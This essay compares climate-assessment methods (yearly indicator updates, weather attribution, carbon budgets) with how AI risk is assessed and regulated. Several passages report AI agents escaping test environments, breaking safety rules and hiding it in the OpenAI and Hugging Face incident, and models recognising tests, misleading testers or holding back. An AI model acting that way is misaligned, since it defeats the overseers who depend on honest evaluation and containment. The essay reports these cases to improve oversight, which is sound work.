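Diplomatic meetings largely set the dates of AI assessments. The UN AI Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The second Safety Report came out on 3 February, the same month as a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This timing is sensible because a report can't inform a meeting that has already happened, but nothing about AI itself makes a year the right interval between reports.

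The harm from a delay depends on how fast the subject changes. The planet is warming by roughly a quarter of a degree per decade, so a six-year-old temperature figure is about 0.15°C too low, which is close to the IPCC's margin of error. AI time horizons change much faster. Suppose the longest one doubles every four months and an annual report uses data that end two months before publication. The report's figure would be too low by a factor of 1.4 at publication and by a factor of about 11 when the next edition replaces it.

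The Safety Report's team introduced Key Updates because the field was moving too quickly for a single yearly report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025). The first update, on capabilities and their implications for risk, is dated 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025), and the next full edition came ten weeks later. Even spacing would have served readers better, since they waited more than eight months for anything new and then received three publications in less than four months.

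### How one score aged

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, show how quickly a figure can go out of date. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put the best score at about 25%. Eleven weeks later, at the end of the year, it was 40%. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported 88%, using data up to May. By September the best models had reached 94%, according to Todd.

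The last step, though it looks small, halved the share of problems the best model failed, from 12% to 6%. An official who relied on the July figure in September would still have been right that the best models solve most of these problems, but might not have realised how little room the test had left to show further progress.

The starting point is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues put the best score at the beginning of 2025 at about 10%, while the UN panel gives 19% for that January. The two teams may have used different sets of problems or different test settings. The rise to 88% is almost ninefold from the lower figure but less than fivefold from the higher one. Assessors could avoid this confusion by keeping a public table of past scores, with the source, date and test version for each.

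### Which findings last

Test scores go out of date fastest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists reasons AI tests fail: models memorise published answers, tests become too easy, and models may recognise a test or mislead the people running it. These findings don't depend on which model is best this month, so they will probably remain useful for years.

Findings that something has happened also last. If an AI agent has broken out of a test environment once, that remains true whatever later models do. But a single new model can overturn a finding that current systems lack some ability. By the summer, readers of the February 2026 Safety Report had reason to worry that this had happened to its sentence on loss of control. An assessor should therefore check negative findings most often, although they attract less attention than record scores.

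Findings about safeguards hold only while the models they were tested on remain typical, so a filter's success against last year's model is weak evidence that it will stop next year's. In its press release on the September brief, the UN leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

Effects on the whole economy tend to change more slowly, because people need time to bring AI into their work. Bengio and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the overall effects on the labour market were limited. A year later, Todd still found no large effect on employment or output. An assessor could set a date for checking each kind of finding:

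| Kind of finding | Example | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Score or time horizon | 88% on FrontierMath | Every month |
| Missing ability | Current systems can't do a certain task | At every major release |
| Safeguard | A filter blocks dangerous requests | With each new generation of models |
| Economic effect | Little change in total employment | Every year |
| Way in which tests fail | Models memorise published answers | Every few years |

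The UN AI Panel has promised to update its preliminary report throughout the year. It could move the first two rows to a dated web page and leave the rest in the report, so that its members don't have to reopen the whole text whenever a company releases a model.

### Repeating the main calculations every year

Climate assessments also go out of date, though more slowly. Without updates, governments would have had to use the temperature figures in the IPCC's 2021 report until late in the decade. Since 2023, a group of scientists led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds, many of them IPCC authors, has published a yearly article that repeats the main calculations of the Sixth Assessment Report with newer data. *Indicators of Global Climate Change* covers emissions, greenhouse gas concentrations, the Earth's energy balance, human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget, the amount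 of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a given limit.

The group stays as close as it can to the IPCC's methods so that readers can compare the results. In its first edition, it estimated human-caused warming at 1.14°C for 2013–2022, compared with the IPCC's 1.07°C for 2010–2019. The group publishes its data and code, and journal reviewers check each article, but no government approves the text.

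Even with a fixed method, the analysis changes somewhat between updates. The IPCC estimated that people could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Three years later, Forster's group put the figure at 250 billion. People had emitted about 120 billion tonnes in the meantime, which explains roughly half of the fall. Most of the rest came from revised estimates, including estimates of how other pollutants affect warming. An annual update has to report these two causes separately, or readers will mistake better analysis for a sudden change in the world.

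#### An AI version

The yearly update is quick because IPCC authors had already spent years arguing about the methods. AI assessors would need to settle theirs first, and the UN AI Panel's comprehensive report in 2027 would be a good place to do that. The panel could specify how to calculate a few figures, such as the best time horizon, the computing power in use, the share of workers who use AI and the number of serious incidents. A small permanent team could then recalculate them every three months. The team would need funding that doesn't depend on AI companies, and data from each of those companies for the same dates.

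Stanford University's *AI Index*, which the panel uses for its count of notable AI models, already comes out every year, but it is a broad survey and doesn't repeat a fixed set of assessed calculations.

Saturated tests would cause the most trouble. Unlike a thermometer from 1950, which can still measure today's temperature, a benchmark from 2024 may no longer distinguish between good models. The team would have to replace tests regularly and run the old and new ones on the same models, as statisticians compare old and new baskets of goods in a price index. Suppose the old test gives three models time horizons of 10, 20 and 40 hours, and the new one gives 15, 30 and 60. The team can multiply the old series by 1.5 and continue it with results from the new test. If the new test gives 15, 50 and 60 hours instead, no single factor converts the old results to the new scale.

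METR's enlarged suite of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4. When a revised test moves estimates in different directions like this, the honest solution is to end the old series, start a new one, and publish both for the period when they overlap. Readers would lose a continuous line on the chart, but they would know how much of the change came from the test.

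### Reviewing the method before the event

After a flood or heatwave, people want to know within days whether climate change made it worse, but journal review takes months. World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, therefore has its method peer reviewed in advance. Its published protocol covers how to choose an event, define its area and duration, analyse the weather records, check whether climate models can reproduce such events, and combine the results. After an event, the group follows the protocol and publishes its study without waiting for that study to be reviewed.

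The main result is often a probability ratio:

probability ratio = P(event in today's climate) / P(event without human-caused warming)

If a heatwave now has a 10% chance of occurring in any year and would have had a 2% chance without the warming, the ratio is 5.

In late June 2021, extreme heat hit the west coast of Canada and the United States. World Weather Attribution published its analysis on 7 July, about a week after the peak, and a journal published the reviewed study in 2022. The group estimated that such heat would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. But the temperatures were so far above anything in the records that the researchers had trouble estimating how rare the event was even in today's climate. Reviewing a method in advance can show that it is generally sound, but it can't guarantee that an unprecedented event will fit the method's assumptions.

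#### Attributing an AI incident

The UN AI Panel's brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident is the closest AI example so far. The panel published it on 21 September 2026, roughly two months after the incident ended, and labelled it an "advance unedited version". That is fast for 40 people on several continents. But AI has no established protocol like World Weather Attribution's, so readers had to judge the method and the findings together.

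A protocol would have been useful for the brief's main question. The UN says in its press release that the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver concern is that the way companies now train agents can give them aims of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Better cybersecurity would address the first problem, but the second would require companies to change how they train their models, so it would help to know how much each contributed.

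Investigators could estimate this by replaying the incident in a sealed copy of the original system. They would run the same agents with the missing security in place, then run differently trained agents without it. As an invented example, suppose the original agents break out in 12 of 200 runs and the differently trained ones in 2 of 200. The original agents' breakout rate would be 6 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 26. A few hundred runs would therefore show that training mattered but leave the size of its effect uncertain.

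Replaying an incident needs much more cooperation than studying a heatwave, because anyone can obtain weather records. A company would have to preserve its logs, the exact version of the model and a copy of the environment, and let outsiders use them. The investigators would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for which incidents to study, because otherwise a company could cooperate only on the ones that made it look careful. An agent might also recognise the replay as a test, and the investigators would have to report that as a possible source of systematic error.

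### More papers than anyone can read

Climate assessors also struggle with the amount of research. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, compares the number of studies cited by the IPCC with the number of climate studies in Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. The ratio fell from 60% in the first assessment to around 15% in the sixth. The reports have still become very long. Two of the three main volumes of the sixth assessment have more than 2,000 pages, and the other has more than 3,000.

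The fall doesn't prove that the authors missed anything important. As Al Khourdajie notes, they may have become more selective, and many papers only confirm what others have found. Experts could help settle the question by reading a random sample of the uncited papers. If they read 300 and found none that would change a conclusion, the true share of such papers would probably be no more than about 1%. But 1% of a very large literature can be hundreds of papers, so the experts would also need to search specifically for evidence against the most important findings.

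#### Tools that find and sort papers

AI tools can take over part of this work. Al Khourdajie describes how they could help at each stage and what experts would still have to do:

| Stage | What the tool can do | What experts do |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Find papers by meaning as well as by keyword | Define the question and look for gaps |
| Screening | Learn from papers that experts have labelled, then sort the rest | Set the criteria and decide doubtful cases |
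| Mapping | Group papers by topic, place or citations | Interpret the groups and write the synthesis |
| Presentation | Keep a "living" map that adds new studies | Check the map and explain it |

At the screening stage, experts might label 1,000 papers as relevant or irrelevant. A program trained on these labels then ranks the remaining papers by likely relevance. In active learning, the experts label further batches, and the program updates its ranking after each one. One team used such methods on about 4,000 case studies of cities and climate policy and found which regions researchers had neglected.

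The UN AI Panel's figure of a 60% cut in screening work appears to come from a *Journal of Dentistry* study in the panel's reference list. Dentistry reviews usually cover narrow questions and draw on well-organised medical databases. An assessment of AI also has to cover company reports, preprints and test results, so the savings could be quite different.

Mistakes at this stage can affect the confidence grades. The databases and the labelled examples may under-represent some regions and languages. If a program trained mostly on English papers discards relevant studies in Chinese, the remaining studies may agree more than the full set does. Authors would then unknowingly report too much confidence. They could check for such errors by having people read a random sample of the discarded papers in every major language.

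Al Khourdajie proposes two roles for the IPCC. As a "producer", it would run tested tools itself, for instance to draw up reading lists. As an "assessor", it would judge maps and analyses that others made with AI and published in journals, as it judges any other paper. The second role fits the IPCC's existing rules more easily, but authors would need enough expertise to find faults in the methods. The AI assessments have an advantage here because they already have members who build such systems.

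#### Tools that grade findings

Grading is harder for a tool, because it has to judge how good the evidence is. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, collected 8,094 statements from the Sixth Assessment Report, along with the confidence levels IPCC authors had assigned. They showed 300 of the statements to three language models without the labels and asked for the right level. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, getting 47% right after seeing four examples. Three people without expert knowledge got 36.3%, and random guessing among the four levels would get 25%.

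All three models overstated the certainty of findings that IPCC authors had graded low or medium confidence. They also told the confidence levels apart considerably better in the volume published before the training cutoff of one of OpenAI's models than in the two later volumes. Lacombe and colleagues suspect that the models were partly recalling the report, but the volumes also cover different subjects, which could also explain the difference.

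Those models are now very old. In 2025 the same three researchers tested newer models that reason at length before answering. These got 48.7% right, and longer reasoning made them more overconfident. Models that could search for evidence got 89.3% right. Some of that gain may come from looking up the answers, since the IPCC's reports are online, including the labels.

A better test today would use findings whose grades nobody has published. The experts writing the seventh assessment could have a current model grade their draft findings, seal its grades, and compare them with their own at the end. Agreement would show that the model can imitate expert judgement, though the experts could still be wrong. Disagreement might be more useful because it would show which findings to discuss again.

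Al Khourdajie wrote in 2025 that AI tools could not critically appraise the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results, and thought that language models lacked genuine comprehension. The second claim is a weak guide to what they can do now, since Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof, and assessors have no comparable way to check whether the evidence on young workers' jobs deserves "low" or "medium" confidence. Assessors can reasonably use AI to question their confidence ratings, but they don't yet have good evidence for letting it set them.

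### What a shorter review loses

Researchers would still need to talk to each other even with faster tools. Buck and colleagues argue that the IPCC's value lies partly in the discussions through which hundreds of researchers reach a shared understanding. An AI system might summarise the same papers in an afternoon, but no researchers would have changed their minds or reached agreement in the process.

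They describe four possible futures, which differ in how far people trust AI and how much of the assessment work it does. In one, trust is so high that groups with political aims publish "shadow versions" of IPCC reports, written by AI from the same literature. In another, a public backlash makes any use of AI a reason to reject a report. These are thought experiments, not forecasts, but they show why a technically better tool could still weaken an assessment.

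Buck and colleagues also consider "living evidence databases" that continuously add new studies. These would be more current than any report, but negotiators need a text that stays the same while they negotiate. A body assessing AI could offer both by updating the database every week and freezing a numbered edition before each meeting.

AI could make discussion fairer, for example through translation. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which people whose first language isn't English needed 91% more time to read a paper and 51% more to write one. Good translation would help many of the UN AI Panel's members. When deadlines are short, those who read English slowly have less time left to object.

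The most obvious drawback of faster assessments is that there is less chance to catch mistakes. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the UN AI Panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and that the IPCC's long cycles allow extensive review of drafts. More time doesn't guarantee better checking, as the Himalayan glacier error showed. But specialists can't correct a draft they hear about only after publication, and those outside the authors' circle are the most likely to hear late.

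Some of this review can happen after publication. The UN AI Panel could invite comments on each brief for two months, then publish an edited version with a list of changes. Until then, it could grade new judgements no higher than medium confidence, unless the authors had used a method that outsiders had already reviewed. Facts such as the date of an incident or a published test score would not need this limit.

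## From graded findings to rules

A regulator cannot tell from a grade such as "medium confidence" what to allow, so someone has to turn the finding into a number or a condition that a country or a company can meet or break. In climate policy, the best example is the remaining carbon budget for a given limit on warming.

### The remaining carbon budget

Warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, as RealClimate explains. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report put the slope at 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. A budget then takes a few lines of arithmetic:

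budget = (limit − past warming − further warming from other gases) / warming per tonne

Past warming is an average over ten years, so analysts also subtract the carbon dioxide emitted since the middle of that decade. They take off a little more for effects such as gases from thawing permafrost. For a limit of 1.5°C, the sums run roughly as follows, in billions of tonnes where the unit isn't degrees:

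| Step | Sixth Assessment Report | Latest yearly update |
|---|---|---|
| Warming people have caused | 1.07°C (2010–2019) | 1.24°C (2016–2025) |
| Further warming from other gases and particles | about 0.1°C | 0.10°C |
| Warming left for carbon dioxide | 0.33°C | 0.16°C |
| Divided by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes | 730 | 360 |
| Less recent emissions and permafrost | about 220 | 220 |
| Published budget | 500 from 2020 | 130 from 2026 |

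The last line differs slightly from the sum above it because the inputs are rounded. The IPCC also includes a term for any further warming after emissions stop. The central estimate for that term is zero, so it doesn't change the result here.

These budgets give an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Anyone who wants a better chance has to allow for the possibility that each tonne causes more warming than the central estimate:

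| Chance of staying below 1.5°C | Warming assumed per 1,000 billion tonnes | Budget from 2020 | Budget from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45°C | 500 | 130 |
| 67% | about 0.53°C | 400 | 80 |
| 83% | 0.63°C | 300 | 30 |

Allan and colleagues published the 2020 budgets in the IPCC's summary. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts this year's emissions at 43.3 billion tonnes. The 83% budget is already used up, and at that rate the 50% budget would last three years and the 67% budget less than two.

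Choosing a row means deciding how large a risk of passing 1.5°C is acceptable, which is a political choice that can't be derived from physics. The Paris Agreement specifies temperature limits but no probability of meeting them, so every government or court that uses a budget has to choose one.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court used a carbon budget when it reviewed the country's climate law in 2021. A government advisory council had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. The calculation assumed a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C and gave Germany a share of the global budget in proportion to its population. A different council could have chosen another limit, probability or share. The judges acknowledged that the budget was uncertain but held that parliament had to take it into account, and they ordered lawmakers to specify the emissions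 cuts for the years after 2030.

The stated chance covers only the uncertainty about warming per tonne. The budget could also be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, depending on how far countries cut methane and other pollutants. That is more than the entire budget of 130 billion tonnes.

The central figure also depends on who calculates it and when. The Global Carbon Project put the budget for January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes instead of 130, and its November announcement gave 150 without a probability. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the 50% estimate stayed at 130 from one year to the next, despite another 42 billion tonnes of emissions, because scientists found that warming had increased less than expected. A law that sets the warming limit, the probability of staying within it and the method of calculation will therefore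 stay useful longer than one that sets the number of tonnes.

### What an AI budget would need

The same arithmetic applies to harm from AI. The earlier example of ransomware attacks on hospitals used invented figures of 200 attempts a year, a 5% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, which comes to $20 million a year. Suppose a government decides to tolerate $40 million a year, and AI has raised the number of attempts to 300. At the same success rate, the damage is now $30 million, which is $10 million below the limit. Each extra percentage point of success adds 300 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $6 million, so the success rate could rise by about 1.7 points, to 6.7%, before the damage reached the limit.

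If each successful attack cost $3 million instead of $2 million, the damage would already be $45 million and none of the budget would be left. Carbon budgets are almost as sensitive, since a steeper slope reduces the remaining budget from 130 billion tonnes to 30 billion. But climate scientists have a tested range for the slope, while nobody has one for how much harm follows from a given rise in a model's abilities. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, because the harm also depends on who uses a model and how well the targets defend themselves.

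Governments haven't agreed on the limit either. California's SB 53 comes closest, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold for size: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't set a probability of such an incident above which a model is unacceptable.

### Capability thresholds and their missing margins

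AI companies define their limits by what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. One criterion in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, was whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels" and tests intended to warn staff before a model reaches one.

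Jackson and colleagues find such thresholds largely qualitative. A phrase like "meaningful uplift" names the right concern, but two evaluators could read it differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set neither a numerical error margin for the tests nor a probability of catastrophe that the company would tolerate. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, did include a buffer, measured in computing power, between the level at which test results should trigger a warning and the level it considered dangerous.

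The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk and apply a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, and for improvements to the model after testing. But each company decides how large the margin is. Estimates of risk may be purely qualitative, so a company can comply without giving any probability. Jackson and colleagues add that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have no consensus on what it would be.

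Regulators of older technologies do set tolerated failure rates. Aircraft designers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which in practice means less than one in a billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one badly damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate such rates because they can list the ways a valve or pump can fail, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the ways a general-purpose AI model can fail. A tolerated rate also needs a unit, such as an hour of flight. For AI, the unit might be a year of one model's use, but no regulator has chosen a unit.

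A margin for test results is easier to set. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks, and the model completes 24 out of 60. The best estimate is 40%, which a regulator could use if it accepted an even chance of underestimating the model. If it wanted a figure that avoided underestimating the model in about 83% of such tests, it would use 46%, which is still below the threshold. For 97.5% of tests, it would use 53%, and the company would have to add the safeguards. The evidence is the same in all three cases, as it is in the rows of the carbon budget. If the rule doesn't state the required certainty, the company can choose it.

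This margin accounts only for chance in the testers' choice of tasks. If the model recognised the test and held back, its true rate could be much higher, and how much to allow for that would have to be a matter of judgement.

A stated tolerance is also useless if nobody checks the estimate behind it. The philosopher Huw Price recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle. After the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

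### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is unusual in having a number. Under the company's policy, the pace has doubled when a year brings "as much progress" as two years would at baseline (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic must "observe or expect" such a doubling, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Alternatively, a model that could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost would meet the threshold.

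On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

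Acting on an expectation makes sense here, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before.

But outsiders can't judge the expectation. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify the future models, the amount of acceleration or the date, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. A climate projection comes with a scenario, a range and usually a grade. Anthropic could use the same form, for instance (with invented figures) "a 70% chance of at least a doubling by June 2027, with the computing power now on order". Such a statement would let others score the forecast later without revealing how the models work.

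The word "expect" also does not specify the required probability. Although METR had found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold earlier, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not done so by 15 July. The threshold therefore counted as reached in July under a rule of "act unless we can exclude it", but not under a rule of "more likely than not". Several developers followed the stricter rule when they added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025.

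Meeting the threshold has had modest consequences so far. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record its critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and assess its models' alignment systematically. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

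### The evidence dilemma

Anthropic's choice is a small case of the evidence dilemma that both AI assessments describe, between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long. If a precaution costs C, the harm would cost L, and the precaution prevents a share r of it, acting pays when the probability p of the harm satisfies

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a harm would cost $1 trillion and a precaution would prevent half of it. The precaution is worthwhile at a price of $1 billion if the probability of the harm is above 0.2%, and at $100 billion if the probability is above 20%. The evidence required therefore depends on the price of the precaution as well as the size of the harm.

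#### How low the bar should be

Price's essay defends one half of this reasoning. He argues that the larger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously, which he sums up as "big bang, low bar". Hospitals already work this way, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse, because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop discussing an AI "doomsday" and attend to present harms. He says that anyone who wants to set the risk aside needs very strong evidence, and that the journal had none, though he doesn't claim that catastrophe is likely.

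In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine three ways to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and find none of them reliable. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no theory comparable to the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which nobody can test on an event that has never happened. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median expert put it at 3%, but the outcome won't be known in time to show policymakers which group was closer.

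Price anticipates this objection. He replies that risk managers often work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, and have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice. He also considers the worry that a large enough imagined disaster would justify stopping almost anything. He answers that we should rely on the experts who raise the concern, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. This will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that those probabilities carry information.

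Much of the conflict disappears once the kind of response is clear. Price sets a bar for taking a risk seriously, which might mean paying for tests or requiring companies to report incidents. These measures are cheap enough to justify without a precise probability. A ban on training larger models would be expensive, and meeting a low bar for attention doesn't justify it. A ban could also do serious harm, for instance by delaying medical research, so sometimes there is a risk of disaster with or without one. Assessors can report risks of this kind without a probability, as the IPCC did in its low-confidence warning about extreme sea-level rise, and let planners decide how much protection to pay for.

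#### Better evidence or a lower standard of proof

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) calls for policy built on better evidence. It proposes that governments help produce this evidence, rather than simply wait for it, through rules that include incentives to test models before release, more disclosure by companies, legal protection for outside researchers and monitoring of harm after release.

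*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns that demands for evidence can help delay regulation. AI companies control much of the research and can choose what to publish, and harms that are easy to measure get more attention than diffuse or future ones. Casper and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, where a 1969 company memo read "Doubt is our product", and fossil fuel companies that used similar tactics. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments learn about the risks, such as registering frontier models and requiring documentation.

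The two groups would start with similar laws, since both want companies to disclose and test more. They disagree about what a government should do before the evidence comes in. Casper and colleagues have the better case when the party asking for evidence is also withholding it. METR's redacted report shows how a company could have good reasons for secrecy and still leave a regulator without proof.

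One remedy is to count missing evidence against the company. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show that a new medicine works before they can sell it. An AI regulator could likewise assume the less favourable end of the range wherever a company declines to let auditors see the data. But no developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so a rule that demanded such proof would amount to a ban. The presumption against the company works better for questions that can be answered, such as whether a model can complete a particular set of tasks.

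### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

Climate history gives some support to the worry about delay. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC was already certain that human emissions were raising greenhouse gas concentrations and would cause additional warming. Two years later, governments adopted a convention under which a lack of full certainty was no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions have since grown by about two-thirds, to 38.2 billion tonnes. They fell by 0.4% in 2026, but total emissions, including those from deforestation and other land use, are still heading for a record (Katz-Rosene, 2026, *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before*).

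Meanwhile, opponents of climate policy deliberately used uncertainty. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as the moment when ordinary citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science. President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The oil company Exxon had less reason for doubt than its public statements suggested. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared Exxon's internal projections with later temperatures and found that most had been accurate.

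These arguments relied on only half of the uncertainty. Under the latest update, there is about a one in six chance that the true budget for 1.5°C is 340 billion tonnes or more, which would allow another eight years of current emissions, and the same chance that it is 30 billion or less. A wide range is therefore a poor argument for waiting, unless waiting would do little harm even if the worse end of the range turned out to be right. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, likewise includes both a modest speedup and a much larger one. Assessors can make selective quotation harder by stating the consequences of both ends in the same sentence.

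Scientific uncertainty explains at most part of the delay. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Greater scientific certainty would not have resolved either objection. The cost of replacing coal, oil and gas probably mattered more than the wording of any finding.

When action costs less, governments can agree on rules sooner, as they did to protect the ozone layer. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still collecting the decisive evidence on what caused the hole over Antarctica. The treaty began with cuts to a small group of chemicals, for which manufacturers expected to find substitutes. It also required governments to review the controls regularly in light of new science, so they could agree on the first limits before settling the final ones. They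 tightened the controls in 1990 and again in 1992.
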